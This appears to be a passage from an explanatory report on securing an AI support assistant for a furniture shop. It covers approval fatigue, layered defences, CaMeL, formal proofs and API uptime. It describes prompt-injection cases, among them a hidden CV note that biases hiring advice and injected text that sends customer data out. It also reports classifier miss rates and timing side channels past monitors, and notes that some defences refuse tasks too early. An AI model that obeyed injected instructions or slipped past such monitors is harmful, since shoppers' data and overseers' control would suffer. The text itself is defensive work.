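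Another group in the study could set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. These rules could have reduced the number of approvals needed, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so standing rules don't reliably stop such actions unless people choose "never".

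People are even worse at noticing that an attacker has taken over their agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's hiring advice, much as in the NCSC's example. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and the paper reports that 2.7% correctly identified one. Technical experts were often more susceptible than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly reports that 36 people supervising a programming agent were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

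When user review fails, the approval requests are partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, of which 105 involved a failure of user review. Of those, 80 involved users who had switched to approving everything automatically, and 31 involved requests that showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because fatigue can also produce them.

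Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt the task and are easy to check. For the shop, this means asking employees for approval rarely and showing them facts when it does. An employee could approve only refunds above £50 and changes of delivery address, instead of a hundred routine replies a day. Ordinary code should fill in the amount and both addresses from the database, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring but false summary. The shopper has to wait for approval, which may take until Monday if she writes on a Friday night.

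### Logs, patches and outside testers

Logs help with an investigation after a break-in, and they can also reveal an attack in progress. David C suggests recording tool calls and perhaps the model's full input and output. He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the address rule blocks three emails in an hour, someone should review the messages that led to them. But an attacker who has rehearsed on the same model elsewhere may succeed on the first try, without causing any failed calls.

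Deleting logs after 30 days limits what a thief could read in them, but the shop then couldn't trace an intruder who, like the one at Salesloft, had got in five months earlier.

Patching removes only known flaws, so it couldn't have protected Zammad's users from flaws its makers didn't know about. A patch can remove a programming bug completely, but retraining a model on a prompt injection only makes similar ones less likely to succeed. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new version and test its security again. For the shop, that means repeating its own tests whenever the provider replaces the model.

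Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI models, spent two weeks red-teaming Anthropic's auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the mode's classifier, and Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

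A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. It can run all year and attract people with skills the company's own testers lack, but it covers only the flaws that somebody finds and chooses to report. ETSI requires companies to publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities. The company also has to act on reports promptly, which Cline failed to do.

### How much layers add

Since every safeguard has gaps, security engineers combine several, an approach called defence in depth. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack gets past all of them with probability

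0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the example to ten layers, which would let through one attack in ten billion. If the ten layers always fail in the same cases, however, they still let through 10%, and nine of them are useless.

Partial overlap can be nearly as bad. Suppose that the shop buys three scanners for injected text, none of which can read words inside an image, and that 9% of attacks use images. Each scanner also misses 1.1% of the other attacks, independently, so each one alone misses 10% in total. Together they miss

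0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.09

so the second and third scanners have reduced the miss rate only from 10% to 9%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect on 560 dangerous agent actions. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules, each checking the action's text for a pattern. The others were language models acting as judges. In the figures below, an action counts as caught if the layer passed it to a human. The last row is based on counts from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

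| Two layers | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Auto mode and human testers | 11.0% and 86.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but nearly five times as many actions got past both judges as would have if the two judges had failed independently. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise, or the models may share a weakness, and Yang's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

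AI-written software has a similar problem. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that programs written separately to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failures. If one model writes code and a similar model reviews it, the review may therefore add little.

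Anthropic's human testers added even less. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Adding a similarly tired reviewer after the classifier would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Yang's rules were deterministic but still missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, rising to 52.9% on unfamiliar material. They blocked only known dangers, so anything not on the list got through. The shop's address rule is an allowlist: it names the permitted recipients and blocks messages to anyone else. The NCSC's advice makes most sense for allowlists, because whoever writes a blocklist still has to anticipate the attack, even when ordinary code enforces it.

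Yang didn't test an adaptive attacker, who would look for actions that get past every layer at once. Against such an attacker, the multiplied figure is too optimistic even if the layers fail independently on ordinary attacks. The shop still benefits from layers that fail for different reasons, such as a scanner, the address rule and an employee who checks large refunds, because an attacker has to defeat each in a different way.

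### The price in usefulness

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against prompt injection and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and speed. Defences that operated on the text were fast but failed against sophisticated attacks. Those that restricted actions could enforce firm limits but often cost up to three times as much to run or refused tasks too early. Earlier tests had made restrictive defences look better than they were, because the tasks rarely required an agent to act on something it had read, as the lamp buyer's email does.

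The shop can rank its safeguards by how much each affects shoppers. They won't notice encryption, separate keys, a read-only database token or a cap on look-ups. The address rule inconveniences the few who write from a new address. Without web search, some questions have to wait for staff, and requiring human approval for every email removes most of the reason for having an assistant. It makes sense to adopt the first group immediately and reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

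ETSI allows companies to consider the cost of controls and their own tolerance for risk, but tells them that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite those controls. David C adds that a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable may be a poor use for a language model.

### What audits and certificates attest

The shop can check its own safeguards but has to rely on documents for the provider's. The available standards for AI are new. ETSI (2025) published the technical specification TS 104 223, which David C's advice refers to, in April 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and in December 2025 it became a full European standard, EN 304 223. NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI and plans separate versions for assistants and agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*,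 has a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no finished version for assistants or agents.

Providers often show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, such as how it grants staff access to customer data. The criteria always include security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate states that a company's system for managing information security meets the standard's requirements, which include assessing risks and following a process for dealing with them. It applies only to the scope named on the certificate. Neither document guarantees that a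 model will resist prompt injection or that nobody will break in.

Auditors give "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute assurance. They usually test samples. Suppose a provider closed the accounts of 400 departing employees in a year, 20 of them late, and the auditor checks 25. The chance that all 25 were closed on time is about 27%, so an honest and competent auditor could easily miss the problem. Controls also depend on people, who can make mistakes or work together to get around them, and a control that worked during the audit period may fail afterward.

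The scope of a SOC 2 report matters as much as the auditor's opinion. The report can leave out the controls of the provider's own suppliers, and it often lists controls that the customer has to operate, such as removing former employees' access. The provider's audit does not cover the shop's own code, so a clean report does not show whether the address rule works.

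## What can be proved, and under which assumptions

An auditor who samples 25 accounts can miss the late ones, and a test with 129 scenarios can miss an attack that works only in a 130th. A mathematical proof covers every case in its scope, including cases nobody thought to test. Engineers have proved security properties of real software. Those proofs are the best argument against the claim that nobody can guarantee anything about an internet-connected AI system.

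### How a proof covers every input

The furniture shop's address rule is simple enough to prove by hand. Suppose this is the only code that can reach the mail server:

`if recipient == order_address: send(recipient, text)`

If the recipient the model outputs matches the address on the order, the email goes to the right address. Otherwise, the code sends nothing. These two cases cover every recipient an attacker could invent, so the shop doesn't have to predict any of them.

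Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to larger programs. Engineers write the property they want as a mathematical statement, called the specification. They also need a mathematical model of how the computer carries out instructions. A proof then shows that every possible run of the program in that model satisfies the specification, and a program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof.

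Language models can now write many of these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also small, so there is little code to trust. But it only checks that the proof shows the specification holds, so someone still has to judge whether the specification describes what they need.

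### Proofs about compiled code

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The operating-system core seL4 took 20 person-years to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses small test programs to feed open-source software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected results of these tests into statements about all inputs up to a set size.

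EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. Testing could not have established this, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

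Attackers often use memory errors to take over a program. If the software that opens shoppers' PDF receipts had a proof of this kind, no attacker could take it over this way with a receipt under 64 MB.

The assumptions limit what the shop could conclude, though. The proofs model each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor, which few web servers use. Claude also fixed some bugs along the way, so the guarantee may not apply to a shop still running an older version of a library. The proofs cover only the listed entry points, so a library may still contain bugs elsewhere.

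Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years also exaggerates how much less work a proof now takes. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification describes, which is much harder to prove than that code doesn't crash. Even so, few companies could previously have afforded proofs about 123 libraries.

Other groups have since extended the method to more common processors. In October 2026, Leip announced a proof covering everything a compiled Linux program does on an x86 processor, the type in most servers (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Because the proof applies to the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions.

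Proofs can cover the secrecy of messages as well as crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind verified compiled code from the library behind the messaging app Signal. They proved properties including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but these rest on only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

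*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the project took four weeks and found no new flaws. When the researchers ran the system on older versions of Signal, it correctly identified their known flaws. This is evidence that the specification was strict enough to exclude real bugs.

The strong form of the claim, that nothing about such a system can be guaranteed, is therefore false. Every guarantee about a machine depends on assumptions, even one about a calculator, since its chip might be faulty. A guarantee is useful when its assumptions are easier to check than the property itself. For example, a programmer can confirm in an afternoon that the mail server accepts connections from only one program, but could never test every email.

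### Rice's theorem and a common misuse

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, to argue that nobody can prove software secure. The theorem concerns what programs do, such as whether they ever email a stranger, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no single method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

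No method can determine, for every program, whether it ever emails a stranger. Such a method would also let us determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. To find out whether a program P finishes, we could write a new program that runs P with its email disconnected and then emails a stranger. The new program would email a stranger only if P finishes, so applying the method to it would tell us whether P finishes.

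The theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular program. The two-case proof of the address rule and the proofs about the 123 libraries are all valid. Fully automatic methods can handle only some properties and programs, while a proof written for one program can use all of mathematics but takes far more work (Tweag, 2026). Programmers can also make the problem easier by rewriting code until they can prove what they need, and an automatic checker can avoid wrongly accepting a program by rejecting any it can't settle.

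Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle to proving things about language models either, because it applies to programs with unlimited input and memory. A model that accepts a limited number of tokens has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all, but in practice there are far too many. A proof that avoided checking them one by one would still need an exact definition of "obeying a stranger's instruction", which is hard to write because the shop's assistant is supposed to act on some of what strangers write. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs.

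### CaMeL and the lamp

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system called CaMeL. A privileged model reads only a trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and answers questions about it, but has no tools. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. It tags every value with where it came from and who may see it, and checks these tags against the company's rules before each tool call.

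The lamp buyer's email can't be the trusted request, because anyone can write to the shop. Suppose instead that the shop has a standing request for everything sent to its faulty-products address: check whether the maker has recalled the item, work out the last day for returning it, and reply. The privileged model might write this program:

```
email  = read_email()
orders = find_orders(email.verified_sender)
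item   = quarantined(email, "Which item is this about?", orders.items)
pages  = web_search(item.name + " recall")
recall = quarantined(pages, "Recalled?", ["yes", "no", "unclear"])
send_email(item.order_address, reply(item.return_date, recall))
```

The first two lines fetch the email and its sender's orders. The interpreter tags the email as untrusted and the orders as visible only to the shop and this shopper. On the third line, the quarantined model picks the lamp from those orders, and the interpreter rejects any answer that isn't among them.

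The fourth line sends the lamp's name to a search company, which the tag on the order would forbid. The shop therefore has to write a rule that allows product names from its public catalogue in searches, but nothing else from an order. The quarantined model then reduces the search results to one of three answers. The last line fills in a standard reply, which the interpreter sends only if the recipient may see everything in it.

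Suppose one of the search results contains an instruction telling the assistant to send the shopper's order history to a stranger. The privileged model never sees the page. The program was complete before the search began, so no wording on the page can add a line to it, although the page could still produce a false "yes".

This protection makes the assistant less flexible. If the lamp buyer also asks the shop to send a replacement to her office, the program has no step for that, because the privileged model never read her email. The shop could add a program for address changes, but the new address would carry an untrusted tag, so a sensible rule would require an employee's approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The drop might be larger for the shop, because its requests come from strangers,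 while the benchmark's come from a trusted user.

The guarantee also has a gap. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes CaMeL's security as argued from its design rather than proved, and models a case in which tags are not enough. For example, the quarantined model could read a shopper's private file along with a stranger's text, and the program could email the stranger one of two stock replies depending on the model's answer. Neither reply contains anything private, so both pass the check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the file, and each email then reveals one bit of information about the file. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them, which should close this gap, but Dongol leaves its analysis to future work.

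### Six design patterns and what they cost

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with serious consequences.

| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What the shop gives up |
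|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "send returns policy", and never sees the result | Answers to any question the list doesn't cover |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Steps that depend on what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each web page and returns only yes or no, and ordinary code counts the answers | Comparing what different pages say |
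| Dual model | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the model with tools handles its output without seeing it | Changing the plan in response to the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks that nobody can plan in advance |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the shopper's message once the model has turned it into a look-up | Replies that respond to her exact words |

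The patterns don't all protect against the same things. With a fixed plan, injected text can't add an email to a stranger, but it can still change the wording of an email already in the plan. Context minimisation stops a shopper's message from influencing the reply, but doesn't block hostile text in the search results.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, but think that agents for specific jobs can. Answering the shop's support email is a fairly specific job. If most emails ask about deliveries, returns and recalls, the shop could handle those with an action selector or a program like the one above and pass the rest to staff. It would lose much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive, but shoppers with simple questions, such as when a return is due, would hardly notice.

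### The fence theorem

In November 2026 Dongol proved a theorem about how a system can stop injections from leaking data. The proof checker Isabelle verified it as part of about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs, which Dongol wrote with help from Claude.

The first difficulty is defining a leak. The traditional standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depend on private data. A useful assistant will often fail this test. Dongol's example is a calendar assistant whose purpose is to send its user's free times, which are private data, to anyone who asks for a meeting.

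Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary one, the reference agent. Both follow the same plan, fixed in advance from the user's request, and the same software, called a monitor, allows or blocks their tool calls. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. An agent leaks which of two possible secrets is real if the attacker can supply the same text in both cases and see different messages come back. The real agent is relatively secure if, for any two secrets it lets the attacker tell apart in this way, the attacker could also tell them apart by sending some text to the reference agent.

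Under this definition, an injection that gets the calendar assistant to send the calendar isn't a leak, because the attacker could have obtained it by asking for a meeting. Sending a password reset code would be a leak, because no honest request would reveal the code.

The theorem concerns a monitor with a fence, a rule that removes certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up her account number and summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the number. Without a fence, the agent may follow the instruction and so send the number to the attacker. A fence removes the agent's tool for opening web addresses when the agent reads the email, so the monitor blocks the call.

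Dongol proves that this works for every plan and every wording of the injection, even if the model follows every instruction it reads. The proof assumes that the fence removes every tool an injection could call and never restores one, that each injection is a single tool call, and that the times at which the model follows injections are fixed in advance. It works because a silently blocked call changes nothing the attacker can see. While the real agent spends time on blocked calls, the reference agent waits, and the two send the same messages in the same order.

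The agent has to lose its sending tool before it looks up sensitive data. If it reads the email, loses the tool, and then looks up the account number, the number is safe. But an injection in the email can still act before the tool is removed and send whatever the agent already had in memory from earlier work.

Dongol places these cases outside the theorem:

- injections that make an agent do something harmful without leaking data;
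- systems of several agents;
- side channels, through which data escapes by an indirect route such as timing;
- guarantees about probabilities or amounts of information;
- tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool or its description;
- tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs;
- mistakes in the plan itself, or a planner that isn't trustworthy;
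- agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes;
- models that decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's response.

The shop's original assistant does not meet the theorem's conditions for at least two reasons. It lets its model choose each call as it goes, and it searches the web. The theorem also would not cover a hostile email that cancels an order, because that leaks nothing.

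The theorem also makes seven assumptions about the running system. Trusted software must carry out the plan. The monitor must decide whether to allow each tool call, and must approve each piece of untrusted content before the model receives it. The attacker must not be able to see any effect of blocked calls or observe the agent's internal steps. Starting a new session must erase everything the model retained from untrusted text. Outsiders must not be able to write to sources that the system treats as trusted. The shop's order database violates this last assumption because shoppers type the delivery notes.

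Even in a shop that met all these conditions, the assistant couldn't reply to anyone if reading an email took away its tool for sending email. Dongol's definition doesn't count this as a failure, since the reference agent can't reply either. Under that definition, a monitor that blocked every call would be perfectly secure.

Alternatively, an employee could approve each reply. If she approves the next email without specifying its contents, an injected call can use that approval to send private data instead. Dongol proves that if she approves the exact recipient and text, only approved replies go out, provided that the model doesn't keep following injected instructions forever. This is a strong result for a tool the shop could build, but it brings back the problem of a tired employee approving nearly everything.

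### How a system can fail while its proof holds

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but takes little comfort in hearing a system called "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things. A system with a correct proof can still be broken if the specification is wrong, the model leaves something out, or an assumption is false.

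A weak specification can miss errors like ChatGPT's caching bug, which showed some users other people's details. A proof that the software never crashes wouldn't have excluded this bug, because software can send data to the wrong person without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them, and someone has to write the rule down before anyone can prove that the software follows it.

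Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications and choosing assumptions has become the hardest part of verification, now that AI does much of the proving. They discuss a case in which Anthropic's Boris Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have Claude describe one of the company's software kits in formal terms, which led to 16 fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding bugs doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this view, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest.

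A mistake in a specification can also be hard to spot. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a case in which an error in the trusted definitions made a theorem weaker than the version in the original paper. The proof checker did not flag the error, because the weaker theorem was true. Claude happened to prove the stronger version as well. Succinct found most of its problems only after building a tool that made the definitions easier for people to review.

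Dongol's definition of a leak can miss something most people would call a leak. Suppose an assistant tells anyone whether a guess at a secret discount code is right. An injection that makes it reveal the whole code still counts as relatively secure, because a user could have told any two codes apart with an honest guess. Dongol points out this weakness and gives a stricter definition that avoids it. The fence satisfies that definition too.

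Attackers can also bypass the verified part of a system. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the Signal proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps and key generation among the parts left out. If the phone app copied every message to an unprotected file, the messages would no longer be secret even though the proof remained valid.

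A proof that Salesforce releases records only to holders of a valid token would not have prevented the Drift theft. The thieves had valid tokens, so the proof would have held throughout.

Even when a model includes every component, a side channel can exist if the model leaves out something measurable, such as time. This happens in Dongol's case of exact approvals. Suppose an injection makes the assistant try to send a piece of private data as an email. The monitor blocks the email unless it matches the reply that the employee approved, in which case the reply goes out slightly earlier than planned. An attacker who sees only the content of the emails learns nothing, but one who also times them learns whether the private data matches the reply. The agent is therefore secure only if attackers can't observe when emails are sent.

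### HAWK and the assumptions behind encryption

Proofs that encryption is secure usually depend on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in a reasonable time. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break the encryption could also solve the problem. If the problem turns out to be easier than experts thought, the proof remains correct but may no longer show that the encryption is secure.

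HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental and designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a much faster attack on HAWK. HAWK's security relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could exploit it, but they didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had one that was feasible to find. Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly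 $100,000. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. At a billion steps per second, that cuts the time from about 585 years to under five minutes. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the security the designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real data at risk.

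NIST's competitions exist to find such weaknesses, and HAWK wasn't the first candidate to fail. Researchers broke another, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. Two years of review without a successful attack is evidence that a problem is hard, but like a clean test result, it isn't proof, because a better attacker may come along later.

Some assumptions have much stronger support. Anthropic also used the model against AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. Researchers have studied AES since before its adoption in 2001. The model made the best known attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Even then, the attacker must obtain the encryption of 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, which is completely impractical. A proof that relies on AES is therefore much more trustworthy than one that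 relied on HAWK, although nobody has proved that AES is secure either.

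## Availability and why uninterrupted service is not promised

Availability differs from the furniture shop's address rule, which even a switched-off mail server satisfies because it never sends an email to the wrong person. Availability requires the shopper's question to get an answer, and that takes electricity, working cables, spare computing capacity and correct settings at several companies at once. A proof about the shop's code can't guarantee any of these.

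### How a hosted model serves a request

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how Microsoft runs models for its customers. An API gateway receives each request. A load balancer then sends it to a working machine with room, which it finds through regular checks called health probes. The load balancer also groups requests into batches and caps the number of tokens waiting. Finally, an inference engine runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The engine keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

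Each stage can fail in its own way. The front end can time out too early on a slow request. In one of Microsoft's cases, it reported timeouts for long requests that the engine later completed. The load balancer can keep sending requests to an engine that has stopped working if the health probes fail to detect the fault. The engine can run out of memory, since long conversations and many simultaneous users both add to the results it must store.

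A separate set of programs, the control plane, manages the settings for all three stages. A mistake there can break many healthy machines at once.

### Two studies of failures at Microsoft

Ranganathan and colleagues sorted 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 by cause.

| Cause | Incidents | Share | Common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or computing capacity, crashes |
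| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment settings, faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers, invalid output |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during updates, badly set alerts |

Automatic monitoring detected 115 of the incidents, or 74%, before customers reported them. In 75 cases the engineers only watched, because the fault was temporary or the system repaired itself. Another 44 needed an urgent change to code or settings, and these changes took the longest. In May, a quarter of the incidents took engineers more than about 49 hours to bring under control.

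About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address customers use to reach a particular model. That suggests Microsoft is good at stopping faults from spreading. But the study includes only incidents at levels 2 and 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the most serious, and the widest outages are probably at levels 0 and 1. It also counts a short incident the same as one that lasted for days.

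*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, while automated monitors detected the rest. The monitors also had a higher false alarm rate for the AI services (11.0% against 3.8%). On average, AI incidents took 72% longer to bring under control.

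The gap probably existed partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since. Monitoring missed 26% of incidents in 2025, which is lower than 38.3%, but the two studies selected incidents differently.

Services can also fail without reporting an error, and this problem won't disappear as they mature. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in depth, the service returned a bad response with no error. Worn-out GPUs, for example, could make a model produce gibberish. A monitor that only counts error messages would miss gibberish that any customer would notice immediately.

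### Outages and partial errors in November 2026

On 23 November 2026 at 09:49 UTC, Anthropic announced that it was investigating errors across its current models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists the API, the chat assistant and the coding tool as affected. According to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), Anthropic had identified the cause by 09:58 and deployed a fix by 10:08. The monitoring site did not list the service as back to normal until 11:08, making the incident 1 hour and 18 minutes long.

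Two days later, a fault affected paying users of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is experiencing elevated conversation errors* (2026). It lasted 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). The fault did not affect the API, so an assistant like the furniture shop's could have kept working throughout. A shorter incident on 9 November would have mattered more to the shop. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) records 42 minutes of errors across 14 parts of OpenAI's API and classes the incident as minor.

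None of these was announced as a complete outage. "Elevated errors" means that more requests than usual fail while others still succeed, and neither company published the share that failed. Some failures affect only certain customers. OpenAI's *Elevated conversation errors for Free and Go users* (2026), from 18 November, concerns two of its plans. Others affect only one function. During a partial outage on 30 November, OpenAI warned that some voice conversations might not be saved to users' chat history (OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2026)).

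Partial errors are worse for an agent than for a chatbot that answers in one step. The shop's assistant needed three requests to the provider to deal with the lamp. If 2% of requests fail at random, the chance that at least one of the three fails is

1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup> ≈ 5.9%

Retrying each failed request once would reduce this to about 0.12% if the two attempts failed independently. During an overload they don't, and thousands of customers retrying at once add to the load that caused the failures. Sensible software therefore waits longer after each failure before retrying.

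Retries can also repeat an action. Suppose the assistant has emailed its reply to the lamp buyer, but the third request then fails. If the shop's code restarts the whole task, she gets a second email, possibly with different wording. The code can prevent this by recording which tool calls it has already carried out.

### What an uptime figure allows

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a service with 99.9% uptime can be down for 43 of them. The shop's assistant needs at least five services to answer the question about the lamp: the shop's own server, the order database, the model, the search service and the mail server. If each has 99.9% uptime and they fail independently, all five work for

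0.999<sup>5</sup> ≈ 99.5%

of the time. The remaining 0.5% comes to about 3.6 hours a month. It would be less if the services tended to fail at the same moment, since the shop loses no more time when two are down than when one is.

The model may well be less reliable than that. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for its API over the previous 90 days, up from the 99.17% it had reported on 10 June. The August figure amounts to 3.9 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If the shop's other four services each have 99.9% uptime, the assistant would be unavailable for about 6.7 hours a month, more than half of it because of the model.

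OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, or about four minutes of downtime a month. Comparing this figure with Anthropic's is not a sound way to choose a provider, because the two cover different months and each company decides what to count as downtime. OpenAI also warns that its figures are averages across all models, customer tiers and types of error. A customer who relies on one troubled model could have a much worse month than the average.

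Outside monitors' uptime figures depend heavily on what they count as downtime. APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* (2026) reported 85.33% uptime for Claude over the 90 days to 23 October, or about 13 days of downtime. Its list of incidents includes one on Anthropic's website for developers that lasted more than six days. If APIStatus.watch counted all of it, that incident would account for nearly half of the downtime, even though the models may have worked normally for most customers.

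Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) counts the hours with an open incident of any severity, which came to 365 of the 720 hours in June 2026. Anthropic reported 99.36% uptime for claude.ai, or about 14 hours of downtime, over a 90-day period that included all of June. Both figures can be right, because an incident may stay open for days while affecting one minor feature. The shop can't work out from either figure how many of its shoppers' emails would have gone unanswered, so it would have to count them itself.

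### Failures reported as successes

Even the shop's own count could be wrong. Web services start each response with a three-digit status code. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. Software usually uses this code to decide whether to try again.

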